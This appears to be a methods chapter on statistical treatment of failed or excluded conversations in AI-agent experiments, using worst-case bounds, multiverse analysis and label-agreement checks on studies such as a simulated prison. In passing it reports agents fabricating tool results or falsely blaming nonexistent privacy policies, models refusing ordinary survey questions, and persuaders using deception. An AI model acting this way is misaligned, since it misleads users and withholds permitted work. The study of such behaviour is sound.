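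Excluding many trials doesn't necessarily bias a comparison. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) excluded 229 of 413 trials in an experiment where people and OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade human targets. In 182 of these, the target's initial choice didn't match the preferences the experimenters had assigned. Targets made this choice before any persuasion, so the persuader couldn't have affected it, and these exclusions narrow the conclusion without biasing the comparison. The other 47, in which the game was never finished, are more worrying because a tiresome persuader might make people leave.

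### What the usual justifications allow

"There was nothing to score" justifies leaving an outcome blank, but the conversation should still appear in the counts, and the analyst has to ask why the outcome is blank. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether judge models give the same verdict when the wording of a question changes. It sorts every response into a verdict, a refusal or unreadable output. It counts unreadable output as a disagreement, because the model finished its answer. It leaves refusals out of the main score, because the provider stopped the model before it gave a verdict. Counting refusals as verdicts would have been worse, because a judge that refused everything would appear perfectly consistent.

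Bellibatlu and colleagues describe analysing only the answered items as "selection on a post-treatment variable", because rewording a question can change whether a judge answers it. They also compute the score with every refusal counted as a disagreement, which is the harshest possible assumption. The treatment of refusals matters because one judge refused about a quarter of the questions on medical passages, while another refused none. Refusals can also be miscounted, because providers mark them with different codes. Software that recognised only one provider's code would report no refusals by other providers' models.

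A software failure can justify a rerun if the evidence comes from the software's logs and the experimenter applies the same policy in every condition. A strange transcript isn't enough evidence, because models can produce strange transcripts even when the software works correctly.

**"Too few valid cases remain."** The prison team gave this reason for leaving out two of their models. It justifies withholding an estimate for a whole model or condition, but not dropping the failures of the models that remain. The results should still include the omitted model's failure rates. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two judges no main score on one task because an account ran out of credit, which left those judges with fewer than the required 100 items. They still published the judges' rates of refusal and unreadable output, and they disclose that they set the 100-item minimum shortly after the first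 judge's results came in.

**"The model is unfit for the task."** An experimenter can use a pilot to choose models that hold their roles under every condition. If a model can't hold its role in the main experiment, that is a finding, as it was for Shekkizhar and colleagues.

Excluding conversations in which a model abandons its assigned position could make persuasion look more successful than it was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models had to argue for an assigned position, and some of them gave it up. When they argued with people who disagreed, they succeeded in 71% of the trials in which they held their position and in 8% of those in which they conceded. An analyst who excluded the conceding models as unfit would therefore remove conversations in which persuasion almost always failed, which would raise the measured success rate.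 About a fifth of the concessions appeared in the model's first message, so pressure from people over the course of the conversation cannot explain all of them.

### Rules in other experiments between agents

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) covers 950 negotiation games between language models. If an agent sent a badly formatted or invalid proposal, the software prompted it again, up to three times. If the agent still gave no valid proposal, the software filled in a default, and the researchers excluded that round. This happened 20 times, always with Qwen 3.6 Plus and always because the provider was limiting the number of requests. The exclusion is sound because the agents didn't cause the failures and Qwen 3.6 Plus wasn't part of the main comparison.

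The retries deserve more attention than the exclusions. The software logged 436 errors of a type that triggers a retry, and 29.4% of games had at least one error of any type. A proposal that breaks the rules may reflect how well a model negotiates, but a successful retry replaces it with a valid one. Anyone comparing the models would want to know how many retries each needed.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, a 2025 study in which one model tries to persuade another, measures unethical tactics only on tasks that the persuader didn't refuse. This is a reasonable way to learn how models behave once they agree to help, but a model that refuses the worst requests is scored only on the milder ones. The study also reports how many unethical tasks each model failed to refuse, which helps readers estimate the rate across all tasks. For example, a model that refuses 60% of tasks and uses deception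 in half of the rest deceives in 20% of all tasks, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to deploy it.

Two other negotiation studies avoid exclusions by giving unfinished conversations an outcome. One of them, *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), had models play buyer and seller in 1,737 rounds and counted a round as a draw if it hadn't ended within ten turns. This rule keeps every unfinished round, and software can apply it without judgement. But it records a draw both when agents keep rejecting each other's offers and when they are stuck in a loop of goodbyes, so a separate label for loops would be useful.

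*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Each request had 90 seconds to succeed, and an agent forfeited the negotiation after three failed attempts. In the forfeits the study examines in detail, eight of the nine attempts timed out and the ninth hit a server error. Counting forfeits as losses makes sense when measuring how a model performs on that particular computer. In a test of how well the model negotiates, however, it penalizes the agent for what may be a fault in the setup, so the experimenter should rerun those negotiations with more time or a faster machine.

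### A model rule

The following rule is for an experiment in which a persuader with either a polite or a forceful personality argues with a target agent. The software privately collects the target's opinion before and after the conversation. The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two personalities in the share of all planned conversations in which the persuader stays in its role and changes the target's mind. A study of argument quality would need a different second clause in the rule.

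1. Count every planned conversation under the personality assigned to it.
2. If the persuader refuses, gives up its position or speaks as the target, count the conversation as unsuccessful and record the reason.
3. If the target breaks down or gives no readable final opinion while the persuader holds its role, record the outcome as unknown. Report the results with all unknown outcomes counted as successes, and again with all of them counted as failures.
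4. If the conversation loops or reaches its turn limit, score the target's final opinion as usual and record the loop.
5. Treat a failure as a software fault only if the logs show one. Repeat a lost request from the saved history. If a fault changed what the agents saw, repair it and rerun every conversation exposed to it, in both conditions. Keep the originals.
6. Never rerun a conversation or regenerate a message because of what an agent wrote.
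7. Have two people label the failures without knowing the personality or the target's final opinion. A third person, equally uninformed, settles disagreements.
8. Choose the models in a pilot that tests both personalities, and don't remove any model once the main experiment has begun.
9. For each model and personality, publish the number of conversations planned, the failures of each kind, the unknown outcomes and the reruns. Give the valid-only result as a secondary analysis.

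## Checking which conversations were lost

A table of failures by condition shows which ones lost conversations, but not what those conversations were like. Experimenters can learn some of this from further checks if they have stored the settings and transcripts of the excluded conversations.

### Where the failures fall

The table needs a row for every combination of model, personality and goal, because totals can hide differences that cancel out. In the prison experiment, that means ten rows for each model, with 40 conversations in each row.

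It should also record parts of the setup that weren't meant to vary, such as the service that ran the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. On multiple-choice questions, 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers were unreadable, compared with 3.4% under ReAct, a scaffold that lets the model use tools as it reasons. That small difference was enough to reverse ReAct's small measured effect on safety, which was a drop of 1.6 percentage points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and a gain of 0.6 points when they were excluded.

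The failure rate also varied by service, from 0.6% of answers on each of two services to 3.0% on OpenRouter, where a limit of 1,024 tokens applied. Gringras had registered a limit of 2,048 tokens for scaffolds, but a configuration error halved it. Many of these failures were therefore probably long answers that the software cut off.

The analyst should then test whether failure depends on the condition. A permutation test works well when each condition has few conversations. The analyst shuffles the personality labels among conversations with the same model and goal, recalculates how much the failure rates vary, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real variation exceeds nearly all the shuffled results, chance is a poor explanation. A single test across all five personality pairings is better than comparing them two at a time, which takes ten comparisons per model, some of which may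 look significant by luck.

A clear difference is a warning, but it doesn't measure the bias. The extra failures may be unrelated to the outcome, like those caused by the formatting bug described earlier.

Failure rates may still differ substantially when a test finds no significant difference. Orca2 failed in 37% of its prison conversations, and each pairing of personalities had 80 conversations. With samples of that size, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two pairings only if their true failure rates are at least about 21 percentage points apart, so it could easily miss a gap of 10 points.

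An *equivalence test* is more useful because it checks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The analyst chooses a margin in advance and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. Gringras used this method on safety scores, with a margin of two points, to separate "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm". For Llama3's failures in the prison experiment, the interval runs from about 2 points more failures for escape to 9 points more for yard time, so the data can't rule out a gap of five points. Reliably ruling out a gap of that size would take roughly 800 conversations per goal instead of 200, even if the true rates were identical. Even then, the exclusions could still distort the results, since two conditions can lose equal shares of quite different conversations.

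### What the lost conversations were like

Comparing the starting features of lost and kept conversations within each condition can reveal whether the conditions lost different kinds of conversations. Useful features are those fixed before the first message, such as the topic, the prewritten opening and the time of the run. In the earlier example with heated and calm topics, both prompts lost 20% of their conversations, but all of prompt B's lost conversations were on heated topics, compared with half of prompt A's. When few conversations fail, the size of such a difference is more informative than its statistical significance. This check can't detect differences that arise during the conversation.

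The turn at which a conversation fails helps narrow down the cause. Since fewer conversations are still intact later on, the analyst should calculate, for each message, what share of those still intact fail there. Failures in the first message can't be due to anything the partner did. In the prison experiment, the guard spoke first and couldn't see the prisoner's goal. If most Mistral2 conversations failed in the guard's opening message, as the published one did, the goal could not have affected those failures. That would explain why this model failed equally often for both goals. The guard's personality could still have had a large effect, because it was in the guard's prompt from the start.

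Failures late in a conversation may be due to a model's context length, the amount of text it can process at once. According to Campedelli and colleagues, Orca2 had a context length of about 4,000 tokens, Llama3 had 8,000, and the other models had 10,000. A conversation of 19 messages might exceed 4,000 tokens, and the model could then lose access to its instructions. If Orca2's failures cluster near the end, the experimenter should check for this before concluding that the model is bad at playing a role. Context length can't explain all the failures, though, because the two models that failed most had the longest context lengths.

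The analyst can also use the timing of failures to test whether failure is related to the outcome. At each turn, the analyst can compare how toxic conversations have been so far between those about to fail and those that will continue. If abusive guards' conversations are unusually toxic just before they fail, that supports the suspicion that excluding them makes these guards look milder. Conversations that fail in the first message can't be compared this way because they have no earlier text.

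Next, someone should read a random sample of excluded transcripts from every condition. The two failed conversations in the prison paper illustrate what a failure can look like, but two examples are too few to estimate how common each kind is. Reading also uncovers mistakes in the software. Gringras read raw responses alongside their scores and found two scoring faults, one of which had created a false gap of 48 points. A modest sample is enough to catch common mistakes. If 30 random exclusions are all justified, the share of unjustified ones is probably below 10%.

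Finally, the analyst can run the harm classifier on all the excluded conversations. For the prison experiment, this would mean scoring 207 more transcripts from the three analysed models with software the team already used. The important comparison is between excluded and kept transcripts within each personality. If the excluded ones are much more toxic under abusive guards but not under respectful ones, exclusion has shrunk the measured difference between abusive and respectful guards. The text before the breakdown is worth scoring separately, because a model that has started writing a whole scene may produce insults that neither agent would have sent in its own role. Persuasion is harder to check this way, since a broken conversation may have no result.

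### Runs lost to repeated retries

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) excluded some of the behaviour it was meant to measure. The study examined what an agent tells its user when a tool breaks without reporting an error, for example when a search for a patient's record returns an empty list or a malformed message with an unfamiliar error code. Four models, all now old, each handled 30 requests with each of four kinds of faulty reply, making 480 runs. A judge model classified each answer as admitting a technical problem, fabricating a result (such as saying that the patient has no record), or giving an "unfaithful refusal", which blames a privacy or security policy that doesn't exist.

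Singh excluded 84 runs, 66 because the agent reached its step limit and 18 because the software rejected its tool call. Of the runs that received the malformed message, 31% (37 runs) were excluded, compared with 13% of the runs that received other faults. Singh found this difference statistically significant and traced it to the Llama models, which tended to keep retrying the tool when they didn't recognise the error code.

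So far this is good practice. But Singh then argues that the uneven losses don't confound the comparison between models, because the GPT models had no exclusions. The table below gives figures for all 120 runs, recalculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Valid runs out of 120 | Fabrication among valid runs | Fabrication among all runs | Valid runs with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
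| GPT-4o | 120 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 120 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 117 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 120 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74.6% | 39.2% | 65 |

GPT-4o-mini did lose three runs, which is a small slip. The larger problem is that the argument is backwards. Failures specific to some models are the kind most likely to distort a comparison between models, because the model is the condition being compared.

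Llama 3.1 8B has the highest fabrication rate among valid runs and the lowest among all runs. The first rate is correct for runs that ended in an answer, but it leaves out nearly half of the model's responses to broken tools. Retrying until the software intervenes is also a response to a broken tool, and Singh could have counted it as a fourth class.

The exclusions also changed the mix of faults. The malformed-message fault makes up about a quarter of the GPT models' valid runs but only about 15% of the Llama models'. Singh charts each fault separately, which corrects for the different mix, but the requests that led to endless retries are still missing from the results for each fault.

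The study's main comparison is between a neutral system prompt and one that tells the agent to protect privacy and data security. Total exclusions rose only from 84 to 100, which could easily be chance. But a test on the totals alone would miss the increase for Llama 3.3 70B, which went from 24 excluded runs to 45 while the counts for most models barely changed. That increase would be very unlikely by chance if the runs were independent.

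Even so, the main finding holds up well. Unfaithful refusals rose from one under the neutral prompt to 15 under the safety prompt. Ten of the 15 came from the GPT models, which had none under the neutral prompt. These models lost only three of their 480 runs across both prompts, far too few to explain their increase from zero to ten.

### Missing ratings for conservative users

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models shift their political answers towards the user's views, which it calls ideological mimicry. In one part of the study, a model read a short biography of a user and then answered a survey question on a five-point scale. The biographies covered 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. The main result was the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users.

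Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of these prompts, even after retries. Ratings were missing for 47% of prompts with conservative users and 37% of those with liberal users. In most of these cases, the model wrote an overview of the issue without choosing a number. Few were refusals, which occurred in 5.4% of first attempts. In a test, the team raised the length limit from 15 tokens to 150 because they suspected it was too tight, but this made no difference.

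Among all usable ratings, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 1.06 points. When the team kept only the question-profile pairs that Gemini had rated for both groups, the gap fell to 0.90. This suggests that the two groups' usable ratings covered somewhat different questions and profiles. The team concluded that matching couldn't solve the problem and dropped Gemini from all the biography analyses.

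Excluding Gemini was a cautious decision, and the team published the figures readers need to judge it. The exclusion can't have created the main finding, because Gemini's answers supported that finding. But it does affect any comparison readers might draw between closed-source and open-weight models. The two remaining closed-source models had gaps of 0.61 and 0.68, below those of all the open-weight models, which ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. If Gemini had been included, with its gap of 0.90, the two groups would have overlapped.

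Claude Haiku 5.5 remained in the experiment, with usable ratings for 88% of prompts. On the first attempt, it refused 25.5% of prompts with conservative users, 16.2% with liberal ones and 11.9% with neutral ones. Refusal rates differed far more by topic, at 72% for questions on abortion and 2.5% for those on Ukraine. The usable ratings therefore under-represent abortion, one of the most divisive subjects in the survey.

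Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also looked at the ratings that Haiku gave only on a retry. The gap between liberal and conservative users was 0.47 points among these ratings, compared with 0.61 among all usable ratings. Because the retried ratings were nearly lost, they are a reasonable but uncertain guide to the missing ones. Filling in the missing ratings as neutral gave a gap of 0.55 points, while filling them in as unfavourably as possible gave a gap just below zero.

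A table of failures should cover every assigned feature, because a table by one feature alone can hide the largest difference. In the study's separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, refusal rates varied more with the user's race than with ideology. They ranged from 25% for mixed-race users to 43% for Indigenous users.

### Errors in the failure label

All these checks depend on the "failed" labels being correct, but people and judge models make mistakes when they assign them. A single agreement figure, like the one for each model in the prison experiment, doesn't show how many of these labels are wrong, because it also counts disagreements about the outcome.

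Analysts should measure the two kinds of disagreement separately. They first reduce each reader's labels to "failed" and "valid" and compare those. Then they compare the outcomes the readers recorded for the conversations both called valid. Here is an invented example of the first step with 400 conversations.

| | Second reader: failed | Second reader: valid |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: failed | 100 | 30 |
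| First reader: valid | 30 | 240 |

The readers agree on 340 conversations, or 85%. Much of that agreement is about conversations that were obviously fine. Of the 160 that at least one reader called failed, they agree on only 100. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader calls 32.5% of conversations failed, so they would agree by chance in 0.325² + 0.675² = 56% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66. This is respectable, but excluding a conversation if either reader calls it failed would keep 240 conversations, while excluding it only if both do would keep 300.

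For Orca2, the range could be much wider. The final labels excluded 148 conversations, and the first two readers had disagreed on 127. If all the disagreements were about failure and the third reader always sided with one of the first two, a lenient rule could have excluded as few as 21 conversations, or a strict one as many as 275. The true range is probably narrower and could be calculated from the original labels.

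Label errors distort results most when they are more common in one condition. If a judge model mistakes an abusive guard's long tirades for role failures, conditions with more abuse will lose more conversations, even if real failures are equally common in all of them. Such differences in labeling occurred in the political study, where three judge models rated free-text answers as for, against or neutral. Pairs of judges agreed on 70% to 78% of the open-weight models' answers but only 40% to 58% of the closed-source models'. Agreement on which conversations failed therefore needs to be checked separately in each condition.

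Reading only the conversations that the judge flagged can't reveal failures it missed, so people should also read those it passed. Singh's human checks had a related gap, since they sampled only runs with one of the three labels. The gap matters less there because software errors determined the exclusions.

The choice of labelling method can change a study's findings. Gringras compared a judge model with a simpler program that detects refusals by keyword. Using the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

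### Repeating the analysis under other rules

When several exclusion rules are defensible, the analyst can apply each one separately and report every result, an approach called *multiverse analysis*. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They noted that one set of raw data can produce many data sets, depending on what researchers exclude and how they code the rest. Their example was research on how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, where relying on one version of the data could mislead.

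For an experiment with agents, the alternatives might include the strict and lenient rules, a rule that excludes only role switching, and one that excludes both role switching and loops. All of them should be used to estimate the same quantity, because results for different quantities can differ even if neither result is fragile.

Gringras applied the approach to language models. The main analysis had 18 versions, which combined three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers. A broader, exploratory analysis had 384. In the main results, a scaffold in which a second agent criticises the first one's answer lowered safety by 0.8 points. But 74.2% of the exploratory versions showed a significant improvement, so a researcher who reported only one version could have defended either conclusion.

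Changes to the experiment itself can matter even more. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 configurations of a test for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. Testing such changes requires new runs, whereas another exclusion rule can be tried on the stored transcripts.

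*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternative versions of an analysis, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. Some versions may also fail to run. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which repeated published social science analyses in many versions, found that one text classifier failed completely in 36 cases because of unsuitable settings, a kind of failure that researchers rarely document. Leaving out those versions without reporting it would repeat the problem of excluding failed conversations.

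Agreement between versions is also easy to overrate. In the earlier example of heated and calm topics, both prompts lead to harm in 45% of conversations. Suppose a lenient, a standard and a strict rule exclude 10%, 20% and 30% of conversations under each prompt. The rules remove heated and calm conversations equally under prompt A, but only heated ones under prompt B.

| Rule | Harm under A | Harm under B | Difference |
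|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45% | 41.1% | −3.9 points |
| Standard | 45% | 36.3% | −8.8 points |
| Strict | 45% | 30% | −15 points |

All three rules share a flaw that makes prompt B look safer, although the prompts are equally harmful. The trend across the rules is more informative than their agreement, because the difference between the prompts grows as the rules exclude more conversations, as it would under selection bias. This doesn't prove selection bias, since a strict rule might also reveal a real effect by removing muddled conversations. If the outcome can be scored for every conversation, an analysis with no exclusions would show that the difference disappears.

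Gringras's study has an example of a flaw shared by every version of an analysis. One scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. It significantly lowered measured safety in all 18 versions of the main analysis, but in every version it usually left the multiple-choice options out of the prompts for the separate parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of the drop in measured safety.

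## Filling in the missing outcomes

Repeating an analysis under several exclusion rules shows how much the choice of rule matters, but each version still drops conversations. An analyst can instead keep every conversation and calculate how much the failed ones could change the result. *Worst-case bounds* are the lowest and highest results the analyst could get by filling in the unknown outcomes with any possible values.

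Trying different exclusions and calculating worst-case bounds can lead to different conclusions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve the software that runs them. One of its main results stayed positive under every exclusion the researchers tried. But under worst-case bounds, its sign depended on how they treated attempts that had broken off or restarted.

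### Bounds on a success rate

Suppose an experimenter runs n conversations, of which f fail and s are valid and successful. If none of the failed conversations would have succeeded, the success rate among all runs is s/n. If all of them would have, it is (s + f)/n. The true rate must lie between the two:

s/n ≤ success rate ≤ (s + f)/n

If 20 of 100 conversations fail and 40 of the other 80 succeed, the success rate is 50% among valid conversations and between 40% and 60% among all 100, depending on how the failed ones would have turned out. The width of this range is always f/n, the share of conversations that failed.

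The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in the late 1980s, including in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, derives the bounds by splitting the success rate into two parts. With Y = 1 for a success and V = 1 for a valid conversation:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | V=1) P(V=1) + P(Y=1 | V=0) P(V=0)

The experiment provides every term except P(Y=1 | V=0), the success rate among failed conversations. Setting that rate to 0 and then to 1 gives the two bounds. Manski suggests that this simple result took so long to appear partly because social scientists wanted single estimates and assumed bounds would be uninformative.

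The method works for any outcome with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as the share of toxic messages in a conversation. It can't put limits on an average sale price, but Manski shows that the median still has limits if fewer than half the outcomes are missing. If 20% of negotiations fail, the median price across all negotiations lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the valid prices.

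The analyst first has to decide which outcomes are unknown. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of image recognition, counts an invalid answer as wrong and treats an outcome as unknown only if a technical failure left no response to score. On one task, only one of GPT's 500 outcomes was unknown, so its accuracy was between 51.4% and 51.6%. A persuader's refusal is also a known outcome if the target quantity counts it as a failure to persuade.

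### Bounds on a difference

For a comparison between two conditions, the lowest possible difference comes from counting every failed conversation as a failure in arm 1 and as a success in arm 0. The highest comes from doing the opposite:

s₁/n₁ − (s₀ + f₀)/n₀ ≤ difference ≤ (s₁ + f₁)/n₁ − s₀/n₀

The width of the bounds is f₁/n₁ + f₀/n₀, the sum of the two failure rates. The bounds apply to the effect among all planned conversations, and bounding the effect in the always-valid group requires a different calculation.

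In the earlier example with heated and calm topics, 20 of each prompt's 100 runs failed. Among the 80 valid conversations for each prompt, 36 were harmful with prompt A and 29 with prompt B. The difference, B minus A, could therefore be anywhere from 29 − 56 = −27 points to 49 − 36 = 13 points, a range that includes the true effect of zero.

Bounds are most useful when few conversations fail. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), one of 720 runs of a software task had no outcome, and counting it as a success instead of a failure changed the estimated effect by only 0.42 percentage points. When a judge model refuses a quarter of its questions, as one did in the JudgeSense study, the range is at least 25 percentage points wide.

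When an experiment runs the same task under two conditions and one run fails, analysts often drop the whole task, which discards the other run's known outcome. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by calculating its bounds over a fixed set of 200 test worlds, keeping every observed outcome and varying only the missing ones. The study also makes no claims about confirmation bias in the model Fable, because 17.5% of Fable's replies in that test were empty and whether a reply was empty depended on the condition.

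### The goal effect in the prison experiment

Campedelli and colleagues ran 200 conversations per goal with each model. The success counts in this table are reconstructed from the preprint's percentages and its table of failures. The effect is the success rate for yard time minus the rate for escape.

| | Llama3 | Command-r | Orca2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard-time successes | 111 | 99 | 30 |
| Failed yard-time runs | 30 | 4 | 71 |
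| Escape successes | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Failed escape runs | 23 | 2 | 77 |
| Effect among valid conversations | 61.9 points | 45.5 points | 16.8 points |
| Worst-case bounds on the effect | 41 to 67.5 | 43.5 to 46.5 | −27.5 to 46.5 |

For Llama3, the lower bound assumes that all 23 failed escape runs would have succeeded and none of the 30 failed yard-time runs would have. That gives 111 successes for yard time and 29 for escape, still a difference of 41 points. Command-r's range is 3 points wide because so few of its conversations failed. For these two models, no outcomes in the failed runs could reverse the conclusion that yard time is easier to win than escape.

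For Orca2, the counts alone don't establish whether escape or yard time was easier. Its failure rates of 35.5% and 38.5% make the range of possible differences 74 points wide, and that range includes escape being considerably easier.

Pooling the three models gives bounds of 19 to 53.5 points on the goal effect. The odds of success are between 2.5 and 32 times as high with yard time, compared with about 19 times among valid conversations. The overall effect therefore remains after accounting for the exclusions, but its size is much less certain than the preprint suggests.

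The effect of the guard's personality, which mattered most for toxicity, can also be roughly bounded. Across the three models, 480 conversations had an abusive guard and 480 a respectful one, and the share of toxic messages among valid conversations differed by about 38 points. If the 207 failures were spread evenly over the five pairings of personalities, about 17% of the conversations with each kind of guard failed, and the difference among all runs would lie between about 14 and 49 points. But the team did not publish failure counts by personality, and if every failed conversation had a respectful guard, the lower bound could fall to −5 points.

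### Orca2's tipping point

A *tipping point* is the outcome rate among failed conversations at which the study's conclusion would reverse. The goal effect has no tipping point for Llama3 or Command-r, because it stays positive even in the worst case.

Orca2 prisoners won yard time in 22 more runs than they won an escape. If none of the 71 failed yard-time runs would have succeeded, 22 of the 77 failed escape runs (28.6%) would have had to succeed to erase that difference. That rate is more than four times the 6.5% success rate among valid escape runs. For each failed yard-time run that would have succeeded, one more failed escape run would have had to succeed.

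| Successes among 71 failed yard-time runs | Successes among 77 failed escape runs at which the effect vanishes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 (28.6%) |
| 17 (24%, about the rate among valid runs) | 39 (51%) |
| 36 (51%) | 58 (75%) |
| 55 (77%) | 77 (100%) |

Some of the failed escape runs, possibly a quarter or more, might have been successes. A conversation could fail after the prisoner had already won, and because each run gets only one label, the success would not be recorded. An agent that starts writing both characters' lines might also write the guard's consent, though few researchers would count that as persuasion.

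Even so, 28.6% is high compared with the valid conversations, where only about 12.5% of the Orca2 prisoners who asked to escape succeeded, and about half never asked. Anything that made success common in the failed escape runs would probably also have made it common in the failed yard-time runs, since yard time is a much smaller favour. If the failed yard-time runs succeeded about as often as the valid ones, half of the failed escape runs would have to succeed for the effect to vanish. A reversal therefore seems unlikely.

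The result could lose statistical significance much sooner. If ten of the failed escape runs (13%) would have succeeded and none of the failed yard-time runs would have, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would include zero. That 13% is close to the success rate among prisoners who asked. Orca2's prisoners probably do win yard time more easily, but the evidence is much weaker than for the other two models.

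### When most conversations fail

The preprint gives no success counts for Mixtral and Mistral2, but their failure counts alone show that bounds would be nearly useless. The range would be 145.5 points wide for Mixtral and 181 for Mistral2, out of a maximum of 200, because a difference between two percentages must lie between −100 and 100.

The valid conversations would support the goal effect most strongly if every yard-time request succeeded and every escape attempt failed. Even then, the bounds would run from −45.5 to 100 for Mixtral and from −81 to 100 for Mistral2.

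An analyst can check for this problem before scoring any outcomes, using only the two arms' failure rates. If those rates add up to 100% or more, the bounds will include zero however the valid conversations turn out. This is because the lower bound is highest when every valid conversation in arm 1 succeeds and none in arm 0 does, and it then equals 100% minus the sum of the failure rates.

### Unreadable verdicts in the AMEL study

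Even a small share of missing outcomes can matter when the effect is also small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict on one item depends on earlier verdicts in the same conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for use or a forum comment was appropriate. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 other questions with answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The models answered each item ten times under each condition.

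Of the 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.1%) had no readable verdict, often because the model gave a conditional answer. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced about two thirds of these. The share of replies without a readable verdict was 9.7% when items appeared alone, 6.3% after mostly "no" answers, 7.4% after mostly "yes" answers and 7.0% after an even mix. If the replies were independent, these differences would be far too large to be due to chance.

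The headline effect was −0.17, or about 5 percentage points. This is the average change in how often a model gave a particular answer, divided by the standard deviation of those changes. When Temkit filled in the unreadable replies in the two most extreme ways, the effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32. That range is nearly four times as wide as the published 95% confidence interval of −0.21 to −0.13, which covers only sampling error.

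Temkit reports that the effect keeps the same sign across the full range, but this probably isn't true of the full data. With 9.7% of replies missing from one arm and about 7% from the other, the formula for a difference gives a range about 17 points wide. That range would include zero, since the effect is only 5 points. Temkit's calculation uses the same 8,387 comparisons as the headline result, so it presumably leaves out comparisons with no readable replies on one side.

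The direction of the effect is also unclear. Temkit describes it as a pull towards the earlier answers, but under the paper's formula, a negative score after a one-sided history means that the model moved away from them. The discrepancy affects how to interpret the effect, but not how much the missing replies could change it.

### Reporting sampling error as well

Worst-case bounds account for outcomes missing from the runs that took place, but not for some variation in counts between one set of runs and another. Manski calls the first an identification problem and the second a statistical one. More data reduces only the statistical problem, because if 37% of conversations fail, a study a hundred times as large will be missing the same share.

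*Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives the usual way to combine the two, which Guido Imbens and Charles Manski published in 2004. Let L and U be the estimated lower and upper bounds, with standard errors SE(L) and SE(U). The combined interval is:

[L − z × SE(L), U + z × SE(U)]

For 95% confidence, z is about 1.645 when the bounds are far apart compared with their standard errors. An ordinary interval uses 1.96 because it can miss the true value on either side. When the bounds are far apart, a true effect near one end has almost no chance of falling outside the other. For bounds close together, z comes from this equation, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

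Φ(z + (U − L) / larger SE) − Φ(−z) = 0.95

Llama3's lower bound compares success rates of 55.5% and 14.5%, each from 200 runs. Its standard error is the usual one for a difference between two proportions:

SE(L) = √(0.555 × 0.445 / 200 + 0.145 × 0.855 / 200) = 4.3 points

The interval therefore starts at 41 − 1.645 × 4.3, or about 34 points. The other figures here come from the same steps, which treat the runs as independent.

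| Model | Worst-case bounds | With 95% sampling error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 41 to 67.5 | 34 to 73 | 1.645 |
| Command-r | 43.5 to 46.5 | 37 to 53 | 1.71 |
| Orca2 | −27.5 to 46.5 | −35 to 53 | 1.645 |

Command-r's uncertainty is mostly sampling error, so more runs would help. Orca2's interval would still extend from about −28 to 47 with a hundred times as many runs and the same rates. For Orca2, the money would be better spent on finding out why conversations fail, or on reading the failed ones.

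A published result should give the range with and without sampling error, because a reader who sees only the combined range can't tell whether missing outcomes or sampling error adds more uncertainty. For Llama3, the report might read: "Among valid conversations, the success rate was 61.9 percentage points higher for yard time than for escape. If the failed conversations could have had any outcome, the difference is between 41 and 67.5 points, or between 34 and 73 with sampling error."

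### Assumptions between the extremes

A common objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too pessimistic. Temkit raises it against the AMEL bounds, since each extreme requires every unreadable reply to push the result in the same direction. Orca2's lower bound is just as extreme, because it requires all 77 prisoners in the failed escape runs to get out and all 71 in the failed yard-time runs to be refused.

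The objection is fair, but applying a valid-only result to all planned conversations also requires an extreme assumption, that failed runs would have succeeded exactly as often as valid ones with the same goal. Manski recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data alone, then adding assumptions to see what each contributes. For Orca2, this gives a range of answers.

| Assumption about Orca2's failed runs | Goal effect in points |
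|---|---|
| None | −27.5 to 46.5 |
| Yard time succeeds at least as often as escape | 8 to 46.5 |
| Each success rate is within a factor of three of the valid one | 6 to 35 |
| Each success rate is within a factor of two of the valid one | 10 to 26 |
| Failed runs succeed no more often than valid ones with the same goal | 8.5 to 19.3 |
| Both goals have the same success rate | 8 to 11 |
| No failed run succeeds | 11 |
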